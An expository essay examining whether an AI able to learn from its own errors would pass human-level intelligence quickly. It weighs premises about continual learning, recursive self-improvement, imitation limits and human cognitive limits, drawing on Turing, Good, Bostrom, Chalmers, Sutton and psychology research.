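# Learning from errors and general intelligence: would a self-improving AI pass human level quickly?

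## The argument and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do, rather than just one kind, such as playing chess. Researchers disagree about when such a system will arrive and how long it would then stay roughly as capable as a person. One argument holds that this period would be short, because a generally intelligent system must be able to learn from its own mistakes, and there is little reason to expect a machine with that ability to stop improving at human level. The argument has four premises.

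1. General intelligence requires learning from one's own errors.
2. A machine that learns from its errors can go on improving.
3. The machine lacks the limits that hold people at human level, such as a brain of fixed size and speed.
4. The improvement is fast, in part because the machine can improve AI itself.

Conclusion: human level would be a brief stage in the development of AI.

Someone can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion. A club chess player can learn from lost games for decades and still level off, so learning from errors is not enough to guarantee passing any given level. The argument needs premise 3 to explain why a machine would not level off at the same point, and premise 4 to explain why it would improve quickly.

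### Where the argument comes from

The oldest parts of the argument come from Alan Turing. In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, given to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, he addressed an objection from logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can distinguish every provable formula from every unprovable one, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. The objection was that a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually find the answer. Turing thought this comparison was unfair, because people forgive the mistakes a mathematician makes along the way but would probably allow the machine none. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

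That point is about making errors. Learning from experience is a further step, which Turing discussed separately. He imagined a machine that rewrites its own instructions until it gets the desired results far more efficiently than its makers had foreseen, and he compared it to a pupil who learns much from a master and adds much more. In the same lecture, he gave a reason to doubt premise 4. He said that no single person adds very much to human knowledge, and asked why anyone should expect more of a machine.

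Three years later Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, which seemed easier than writing an adult mind by hand. A reward signal would make the behaviour just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. He also compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a small pile from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds are like the small pile, since an idea put into them produces on average less than one new idea. A few minds produce more than one, and whole theories come from those. He asked whether a machine could be built to do the same, but said that his analogy was meant to encourage belief and was not a convincing argument.

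The loop in premise 4 comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, and he expected such machines to design all the machines that came after them. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This reasoning is hard to fault, but it starts with a machine already far above the cleverest person. The conclusion is about how quickly a machine would get there from ordinary human ability, which Good doesn't address in this passage.

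In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI progress to a railway line with human-level intelligence as one stop: "The train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station." He thought AI would probably move quickly past human level.

*From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), states premise 3 in more detail. It lists advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power. A program can run faster on faster hardware, hold far more in working memory, and move from one computer to another. Engineers can copy it exactly, along with everything it has learned, and the copies can pool their experience. By contrast, a clerk who has mastered a difficult procedure can only teach it slowly to the next clerk. Genewein and colleagues therefore consider a plateau near human intelligence unlikely,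 at least for large collectives of AI systems, and expect diminishing returns or limits on computing power to determine where progress stops.

### How a present AI model learns

Present AI systems learn from errors, though on a very different schedule from people. A chatbot runs on a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are random at the start of training. The network takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. In base 2, the error is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 10 bits if it was 1/1,024.

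For each weight, the program works out how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $E$ is the error, $w$ is one weight and $\eta$ is the step size. Repeating these small corrections over an enormous amount of text produces a network that writes fluently and has learned much of what people have written.

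Developers then refine the model further. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, gains in capability come increasingly from this later phase. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The verifier is whatever determines whether an attempt was right, and may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a human judge or another model. In the board game Go, the rules are enough to verify the result because they determine who won. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence* describes how AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system, used no human games and played itself millions of times, improving in days by as much as a person might in a lifetime.

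A score carries little information. Turing observed in 1950 that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments can take in no more information than the number of those signals. A pass or fail at the end of a long task is one bit, and it does not show which of several hundred steps went wrong.

Once the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed, so conversations with users don't change them. This has a practical reason as well as technical ones. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies lost certification as the main drawback of changing a released model. Benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights, so they don't cover a model whose weights have since changed.

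### Learning within a task, in training and after release

Learning from errors means improving later behaviour because an earlier attempt failed. An AI system can do this at three points in its lifetime, and the following example illustrates how they differ. Suppose an AI assistant that files customs forms for a small importer swaps the day and month in a delivery date, and the customs website rejects the form.

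Within the task, the assistant reads the rejection notice, swaps the numbers and files again. This is in-context learning, which is improvement during one session from material the model has just read. The model's weights have not changed, so unless something else has kept a record, the assistant can make the same mistake in its next session.

In *training*, the developer builds a practice copy of the website, has the model file a hundred thousand forms, and adjusts the weights according to which ones go through. The next version rarely swaps a date. The improvement lasts, but it requires engineers and a new release.

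In continual learning, a system keeps learning after release and retains what it learns. The assistant that got the date wrong on Monday gets it right on Thursday and every week after that, without a new version from the developer and without getting worse at the invoices it already handled. Of the three senses of learning from errors, this is the closest to what an employer means by saying that a new clerk learns from mistakes.

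Engineers can imitate continual learning without changing the weights. For example, the assistant can write "day before month" in a file and read the file at the start of each session. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four places where a self-improving system can change: the text in front of the model, a store of memories or skills, the weights, and the surrounding program code. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback after deployment while their weights stay frozen. A written note is enough for a rule about dates. It is much less clear whether notes can also capture an experienced clerk's sense of which declarations will be inspected, and only experiments can settle that question.

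In every case, something has to reveal the error. If the website accepts a form with the wrong tariff code, the assistant cannot learn from the mistake until an inspector writes about it, perhaps months later.

It is easy to switch between these meanings partway through the argument. Premise 1 is appealing mostly because people keep learning from experience throughout their working lives. Premise 2 can be true even if no released model learns anything lasting from its experience, because developers can improve the series by training each model on the failures of the one before. If premise 1 is right, a model that cannot keep learning is not generally intelligent, but that doesn't settle how capable later models in the series can become.

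Premise 4 needs something further, since an assistant that gets better at forms doesn't necessarily get better at building assistants. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system's improvements to AI make the next round of improvement more productive. Usage varies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even where people still do almost all the work or where the gains soon fizzle out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defines its subject as AI that can improve itself better than its human creators can improve it. An AI could meet that standard while remaining weaker than people at other work.

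Such a loop does not guarantee acceleration. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a system may get better at improving AI for a few generations without any lasting speed-up, because returns can diminish and each change can take more resources to check.

### Why human level is a range

"Human level" means performance about equal to that of people at a stated task or set of tasks, so it has no definite meaning until someone says which tasks and which people. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They set a far higher bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A competent professional, the best individual alive and a large research institute all fall between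 those two levels. Two forecasters who both expect AI to "pass human level quickly" may therefore have different start and end points in mind.

The human range for a task is the span from a beginner or ordinary person to the best person. Bostrom's argument that AI would pass human level quickly depends on this span being narrow. In a 2015 talk, quoted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, he said most people picture intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Albert Einstein or the physicist Ed Witten far away at the other. He thought this picture was wrong for AI. In the extract in Future of Life Institute's *What Happens When Our Computers Get Smarter Than We Are*, AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a chimpanzee, more years to reach the village idiot, and then "a few moments" to pass Witten. This may be right, but it depends on distances along a scale that nobody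 has yet defined, and how far apart two people seem to other people is poor evidence for or against it.

Real systems also cross the range at different times for different tasks. The assessment that heise online covered in February 2026 found that general-purpose models excel at complex work but fail at simple jobs such as counting objects. Genewein and colleagues infer that the first AI to match the median person on every task will already be superhuman at many of them. Better tools and textbooks also raise what people can do, so the bar for superintelligence fixes the experts' technology at a particular year.

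### How quick is quickly?

Compared with the history of science, "quickly" could describe either a few months or thirty years at human level, though these would be very different events. A claim about speed therefore needs a unit of time and a defined start and finish. If progress is steady, the time AI spends in the human range is the width of that range divided by the speed of progress.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware per dollar improves about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient, for a combined factor of 11.25, which they round down to ten. Suppose, purely for illustration, that going from an ordinary accountant to the best accountant alive takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute.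 At tenfold a year, this would take three years. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year, and it would take about four and a half years. If AI's own contribution raised growth to a hundredfold a year, it would take eighteen months. If the required increase were ten billionfold instead, it would take a decade at tenfold a year.

The three-year figure assumes that AI improving AI does not speed up progress. If the range is narrow, ordinary progress alone could make human level a short stage, and the conclusion would hold even if the loop in premise 4 failed. The conclusion depends much more on that loop if the range is wide.

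Claims that the crossing would take months also have to account for what Ord calls the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If a new model takes six months to produce, a three-month crossing is too short for even one full round of improvement. Either a single generation would have to cross the whole range, or the rounds would have to become much shorter. An intelligence explosion, meaning a very rapid rise in capability driven by AI improving AI, would need something like one of these. Some economists use the term only for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, which none of the four premises requires.

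Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the argument:

| Kind of evidence | Bears mainly on | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | Premises 1 and 2 | Must a general intelligence learn from its errors, and in which sense? |
| Studies of human learning | Premise 3 | Which limits come from the brain, and which from the task? |
| Mathematical models | Premises 2 and 4 | Under what conditions does improvement speed up or fade? |
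| Controlled experiments on AI | Premises 1, 2 and 4 | Do systems learn from their own failures, and for how many rounds? |
| The historical record | Premise 3 and the conclusion | How long has AI taken to cross the human range at particular tasks? |
| Observation inside AI companies | Premise 4 | Is AI already speeding up AI research? |
| Expert forecasts | The conclusion | How long do informed people expect human level to last? |

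## Conceptual arguments: must a general intelligence learn from its errors?

Researchers mean different things by general intelligence, so Premise 1 is true by definition for some and an open question for others. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. It also sorts them by which tasks count: anything at all, anything people can do, or only the important ones.

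### Definitions with and without learning

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition doesn't mention learning. A system that already knew how to do every job and never learned anything more would qualify, so anyone who uses this definition has to defend premise 1 with empirical evidence.

The AI researcher François Chollet took the opposite view in 2019. He measured intelligence by "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, after allowing for what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, but one needed a thousand practice games and the other needed ten million. The first is more intelligent on Chollet's measure. This makes learning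 part of intelligence by definition, but not quite learning from *errors*, since a pupil can learn a good deal by watching someone who makes none.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and others proposed a definition that falls between these two. It requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as measured on a list of abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of intelligence testing. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the proposal, reports that AI models score effectively zero on one of these abilities, long-term memory storage.

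How much that zero matters depends on how the scores are combined. If ten abilities have equal weight and a system scores perfectly on all but memory, where it scores zero, its arithmetic mean is 90%. With this kind of average, which Hendrycks and others use, the other abilities can nearly make up for missing memory. The system's geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero however high the other scores are. Premise 1 needs something like the geometric mean, and choosing between the two averages is a judgement about how far the other abilities depend on memory.

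Learning also requires more than memory, as *Continual Learning* points out. A home robot may be able to recall which plants it watered last week, but it has learned something if it notices that the ferns keep dying and waters them more.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for dropping the word "general" because people aren't general either. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, who is weak next to an ordinary chess program and looks strong only because other people are weaker. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems within a lifetime.

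In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This is a reasonable target for research, but it doesn't help the argument about human level. Any such system can surpass people at everything by definition, but the dispute is about whether a system that learns from its errors would meet that definition.

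Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, holds a similar view. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagined a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. On this view, a system could be superintelligent on the day of its release and still be worse at accounting than a second-year accountant. "Human level" can therefore refer to how well a system learns or how well it does a job, and it might surpass people in learning ability years before it surpasses them in job performance.

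### Why a released model might have to go on learning

Read as a factual claim, premise 1 means that nothing could do the range of work people do without learning as it went. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, has the most developed argument for this. He calls it the big world hypothesis, and explains it with his former student Khurram Javed in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The world contains many other minds, each about as complex as the learner's own, so no mind can model all of it accurately, and whatever a system knows is a rough approximation. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the system ends up in. Its makers can't know that in advance, so the system has to adjust after it gets there.

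In an earlier conversation, Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton applied this to ordinary jobs. He said that a new employee becomes useful by learning what their particular clients like, which no amount of general training can teach.

I think most of this is hard to dispute, but it proves less than premise 1 needs.

The argument shows that a system that stops learning will fall short of the best possible performance. But to pass human level, a system only has to outperform human experts, who also fall short of it.

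A second argument is that having a skill includes being able to adapt it. A customs clerk who can file declarations can also cope when the tariff schedule changes or smugglers try something new. A model with fixed weights has only the skill that fit the world during its training. On this view the model must also learn *quickly*, because if it fails thousands of times before adjusting to a change, the damage is already done. The argument is strongest where opponents or rules keep changing. In chess, by contrast, the rules stay the same, and a program far enough ahead of Carlsen probably stays ahead however long he studies it.

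Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and left the company partly over this problem, argues that current models lack abilities that general intelligence requires. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he makes two separate complaints. One is that a model has no good mechanism for updating its internal knowledge after a failure. The other is that models can't work through a difficulty and get unstuck, and he wouldn't call a system AGI until it could. A model might learn to get unstuck within a single task and still retain nothing from it afterward.

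### Whether notes and retraining can do the same work

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that written notes can't replace learning from one's own errors. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. Patel thinks no student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

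His own experience with models was more mixed. When he co-wrote essays with one, its early suggestions were bad, but they became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs. This in-context learning was lost when the session ended. A coding assistant that compressed its session into a summary would later undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

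*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out the opposite case. A model with a long enough context window, good retrieval and sensible management of its notes may do the work of a continual learner without any change to its weights, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The saxophone example also favours Patel's argument, because so little of playing an instrument can be put into words. Much office work is easier to write down, like the date format on a customs form.

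New concepts are a harder case. AI researchers have debated a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra, then given a linear algebra textbook to read. The model produces each word by passing the text through a fixed number of processing layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and there may be too few layers to build all of this up from nothing for each word. A human student has weeks to learn the material, and her brain changes as she learns. The reply is that the model can write down its conclusions and read them back, so each pass can build on the last. This helps only if the model can understand its own notes better than it understood the textbook, which argument alone cannot settle.

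Frequent retraining is the other substitute. Baseten (2026), a company that sells AI infrastructure, considers continual learning for specialised tasks essentially solved, because companies already collect data and retrain their models if conditions change. Javed accepts that this is a form of continual learning, citing the coding company Cursor, which gathers data from many users and updates its model in batches. But he objects that a user who wants to teach the model one specific thing has to compete with everyone else's data. Updating the weights from one person's corrections alone tends to damage the model's existing knowledge.

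A fixed model may also be good enough to need very little learning from errors. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, surpassed every human player at several board games without learning anything during a match. Language models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026) notes that they also prove new theorems. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case. The consequences of a step in a proof follow from known rules, so a system can compute them, whereas it has to try an action in the physical world to find out its consequences. That difference is real, but it divides tasks by subject and still leaves a fixed model plenty of valuable work.

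So premise 1 fails as a claim about any single released model, at least for definitions based on performance. It seems much more plausible as a claim about the developer and the model together, since developers can train each model on the failures of the one before. Javed asks who would produce the training data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. As long as nobody would, the developer and the model can together improve past human level, but only as fast as people can find and fix the model's faults.

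Even if lasting learning needs a new invention, a long delay doesn't follow. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the time since the last breakthrough is also the median wait for the next. If $a$ is the time already elapsed, the chance that the wait is at most $t$ is

$$P(T \le t) = \frac{t}{t+a}$$

which reaches one quarter at $t = a/3$. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old when the essay appeared, so the rule gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years. This is a crude way to forecast, but it does put the burden on anyone who infers "far away" from "not yet invented". Tworek himself, as The Decoder reports, regards continual learning as an additional requirement and still expects AGI by about 2029.

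If learning on the job is the last ability an AI system gains, the system will already know more law, chemistry and programming than any one person, so it might spend less time at human level than if it had gained the ability earlier.

### From "can learn" to "passes human level"

The philosopher David Chalmers argued for this step in 2010, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He calls a method of building AI extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. His argument runs:

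1. If people build human-level AI, they will build it by an extendible method.
2. If the method is extendible, people will soon have the capacity to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than any person.

It follows that AI passes human level soon after reaching it, unless there is a "defeater", which is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others. Chalmers lists disasters, such as a war that destroys the laboratories; disinclination, if nobody wants to go further; and active prevention, such as an enforced ban.

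The first step is open to doubt, because not every method of producing human-level intelligence is extendible. Human reproduction isn't, since parents who put more effort into it don't get more intelligent babies. An exact copy of a human brain in software might have the same problem. Training a neural network looks far more extendible, because developers can add computing power, data or better algorithms. But the first step also depends on how much they must add, since it assumes the method can be improved "easily".

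Chalmers's argument also doesn't depend on premise 1. It requires that the way people build the system be extendible, and a series of models with fixed weights could meet that requirement.

### The ceiling on imitation

One reason a method might not extend past human level is that it works by copying people. Sutton's main complaint about language models is that they learn what a person would say, and never find out whether it was right. The mathematics of the first phase of training bears him out. If $p$ is the distribution of what people write next and $q$ is the network's prediction, the average error is

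$$L = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$$

and this is smallest when $q = p$. The ideal network reproduces human writing exactly, mistakes included. If 70% of accountants in the training text treat a certain lease wrongly, the network does best by giving the wrong treatment a probability of 70%.

This ceiling depends on the question and on how the network chooses its answer. Suppose 60% of accountants get each of a hundred questions right. A network that imitates a random accountant scores about 60, but one that always gives the most probable answer scores 100, which beats the average accountant, because the majority is right each time. The same policy always gets the lease question wrong. Imitation can also combine the knowledge of a good lawyer with that of a good chemist, which makes the network broader than either. But it provides no signal in favour of an answer that hardly anyone has given.

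Learning from scored attempts provides that signal, because a winning move earns the reward even if no person has ever played it. Sutton attributes AlphaZero's improvement over AlphaGo to dropping human games and learning from experience alone. Sutton, who plays chess, was struck by how patiently AlphaZero gave up pieces for a better position.

It can learn from an error well before the game is over, too. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent, trains a second estimate, the value function $V$, to predict the final outcome from the current position $s$. After each move the system computes

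$$\delta = r + V(s_{\text{new}}) - V(s_{\text{old}})$$

where $r$ is any reward received at once. If taking a bishop raises the estimated chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.62, then $\delta$ is 0.12 and training reinforces the move immediately. Sutskever suggests that people have something similar and very robust: a teenager learning to drive can tell at once that it is going badly, without an examiner in the car, and is competent after about ten hours.

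In a later reply to Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel disagreed that starting from imitation is a dead end. He compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was still worth burning to reach something better. Imitation makes a model competent enough to get some attempts right, and until it can do that, scoring has nothing to reward. Developers now use both imitation and scoring, so human examples no longer set a fixed ceiling. The limit now depends on how well the model's attempts can be checked. A proof checker can recognise a proof that no mathematician would have found, but it may take years to learn whether a novel or a business strategy was any good, and a human judge may not recognise work much better than their own.

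### One learner with many copies

Patel's most interesting argument for premise 2, made in June 2025, starts with a hypothetical system that learns on the job about as well as a person. If developers put copies of it to work across the economy as bookkeepers, paralegals and video editors, and merged what the copies learned, one system would know how to do every job. Patel argued that it could quickly become, in effect, a superintelligence "without any further algorithmic progress", because people can't merge their minds in the same way.

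If this works, the system would stay at human level only briefly, even without AI improving AI, so the conclusion holds without the second half of premise 4. The system would first become superhuman in breadth. Almost no one can match both a competent bookkeeper and a competent paralegal, but doing so wouldn't make the system a better bookkeeper than the best one alive. For that, the many copies doing the same job would have to learn more from their combined experience than one person can learn in a career.

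The weak point is merging what the copies have learned. Sutton agreed that sharing knowledge across copies would save a great deal, but he wasn't sure that a copy could be merged back in after it had changed enough. He also expected corruption to become a serious concern, since anything a mind takes in from outside might contain the equivalent of a virus. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that tasks sharing one network can compete for its capacity, so that training on one makes it worse at another. They conclude that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein structures and fold laundry. Many employers would also refuse to let a rival's copy benefit from what their own copy had learned about their clients.

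By December 2025, Patel had come to doubt that it would happen suddenly. In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that month, he expected continual learning to arrive in pieces, as in-context learning had, with early versions that count as progress but fall well short of human learning. He therefore didn't expect runaway gains for the first company to develop it. If continual learning arrived gradually, the pooled learner would be worse than people at learning for a long time, though it might already be better than them at many jobs.

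### How much learning premise 4 needs

Suppose the customs assistant does update its weights after release, but it needs two thousand rejected forms to stop swapping the day and the month, and it doesn't apply the lesson to invoices. It satisfies premise 1 as most people would state it, because it learns from its errors and the improvement lasts, but nothing about it suggests rapid improvement.

To support premise 4, the learning would have to be quick, carry over to unfamiliar problems and extend to AI research itself, where testing an idea may take weeks of computing. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Showing that a system learns in the weak sense does not show that it learns in the strong sense that premise 4 requires.

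## Studies of human learning: which limits would a machine escape?

According to premise 3, the club chess player levels off because of the limits of a human brain. The premise supports the argument only if the limit comes from the brain rather than the task, since a machine would face the same task, and only if the machine has no worse limit of its own. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured many human limits, mostly in experiments that last minutes or days. Becoming an expert takes years, so these measurements are better evidence about what slows people down than about where they stop improving.

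### How the brain registers an error

The best-known evidence comes from monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and learning. A small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of fruit juice followed. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired the burst after the light instead of after the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, the cells fired well below their usual rate when the juice should have arrived. Between 55% and 80% of dopamine cells responded to rewards in this way.

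These bursts and dips match the error $\delta$ in temporal difference learning, the method Sutton helped invent. In a simple example, the juice is a reward of 1 and there is no discount for delay. An untrained monkey expects nothing, so the juice gives $\delta = 1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. After training, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so $\delta$ is 1 at the light and $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ at the juice. If the juice doesn't come, $\delta = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$.

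*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that later work both strengthened and complicated the link. Many laboratories have replicated the finding in several species. An experiment with rats also gave causal evidence. A rat that already expects food after one signal learns nothing about a second signal presented alongside the first, because the food is no surprise. When experimenters switched on rats' dopamine cells, the rats did learn about the second signal. But dopamine cells also respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and dopamine supports some learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to revise the simple account heavily or to abandon it.

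If brains and machines learn from errors by roughly the same rule, that rule can't be what keeps people at human level, and it doesn't by itself take a machine beyond that level. The machine's version looks better in one respect. Training computes a separate correction for every weight in a network, whereas in the model that Schultz and colleagues proposed, dopamine cells send one number to large parts of the brain at once. Yet people need far fewer examples than networks do, and nobody has fully explained why.

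### Whether people learn less from their own failures

A brain can register an error and still learn little from it. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists socially motivated thinking among the human handicaps that a digital mind could avoid. Hurt pride would be an obvious example, and for a while psychologists seemed to have measured how much it impairs learning.

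In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach ran five studies with 1,674 people. In one, telemarketers took a ten-question quiz about customer service. One group then heard about the first four questions they got right, and the other about the first four they got wrong (Association for Psychological Science, *Do We Really Learn From Our Mistakes?*). Each question had only two possible answers, so both kinds of feedback revealed the correct one. Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, reports that the success group scored 62% on a later test and the failure group 48%, about what guessing would produce. It also reports scores of 80% and 59% on a similar task with unfamiliar symbols. People learned equally well from other people's failures and successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that failure threatens self-esteem, so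 people stop paying attention.

Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, found a serious problem with the symbol task. A participant guesses which of two symbols means "bird", and the later test asks which of the same two means a lifeless object. Suppose she learns nothing from the feedback and simply sticks to her first idea. If the experimenter told her the first guess was right, her consistent answer scores as correct. If the experimenter told her it was wrong, the very same answer scores as incorrect. Let $\lambda$ be the chance of learning from feedback, equal for both groups, and $\rho$ the chance that someone who learned nothing answers consistently. Then

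$$P(\text{correct after success}) = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\rho$$

$$P(\text{correct after failure}) = \lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-\rho)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.7$, the scores are 85% and 65%. This difference is about the size of the published gap, although people in this example learn exactly as much from failure as from success. Spiller then gave 395 people the task without feedback and assigned them to "success" or "failure" only after they had finished. The success group scored 86% and the failure group 11%.

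In their reply to Spiller in *Psychological Science*, the original authors accept that consistency explains the results of some versions of the task, but not of their own. Other experiments suggest that any real effect is easy to remove. In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) replicated the gap, but found no significant gap when they described the same payments as losses for wrong answers instead of earnings for right ones. However, they used the task that Spiller criticises. In *Learning from failure*, Gok and Fyfe (2024) ran six experiments with 1,306 people, and the disadvantage of failure disappeared or reversed when a short lesson followed the feedback. Together, these studies are weak evidence for a deep human inability to learn from failure, so a machine would probably gain little just because failure doesn't hurt its pride.

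*You Think Failure is Hard?* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2022) describes two obstacles to learning from failure. One is pride. The other, which machines also face, is that failure carries less direct information than success. If a question has $k$ equally likely answers, a correct guess provides $\log_2 k$ bits and a wrong guess only $\log_2\frac{k}{k-1}$. With two answers, either guess provides 1 bit. With ten, a correct guess provides 3.3 bits and a wrong one 0.15. A researcher with a thousand equally promising approaches to a problem learns about 0.0014 bits from finding out that one of them fails. People and machines therefore learn least from errors on the hardest problems, unless something also reveals why the attempt failed.

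### Speed and working memory

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, which is much slower than people feel they are. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits a second. The estimates for all the activities in the paper, including Tetris and reading, range from about 5 to 50 bits a second.

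The figure counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist who presses a key slightly harder, which adds nothing because the text is the same. This also leaves the figure open to challenge. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but says that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system, and that the limit doesn't appear to apply there. This objection matters more for a dancer than for accountants and AI researchers, whose work is mostly deliberate thought.

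Present AI systems clearly escape this limit. At five bits a word, the rate used for the typist, a model that writes 60 words a second produces 300 bits a second, as much as thirty typists, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. People can follow only one line of thought at a time, and Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Organisers of contests in StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, let programs play against people only after slowing the programs to a human rate of action.

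But speed and quality are different things. A club player with ten hours for each move would probably still lose to Magnus Carlsen.

Working memory is what a person can hold in mind and work on at once. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on the data needed to hold machines to human limits, cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate of seven items, give or take two. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued for about four, based on experiments that stop people from rehearsing the items or grouping them into larger units, for example by having them repeat a word aloud while they look at a list.

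Each of the four items can be anything the person already knows as a unit. A pension scheme may be one item to a tax adviser and a dozen to a trainee. Because practice loosens the limit, it is a better explanation of why beginners struggle than of why experts level off. A language model can hold an entire book in its context at once, far more than any person can keep in mind. But it can still lose track of what matters, as Patel's coding assistant did when its summary left out the reason for an earlier change.

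### Forgetting, fatigue and lifespan

In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and timed how long it took him to learn them again. When he relearned a list a day later, he saved only about a third of the original time. A released model escapes this kind of forgetting because its weights are fixed, but further training can damage the skills it already has.

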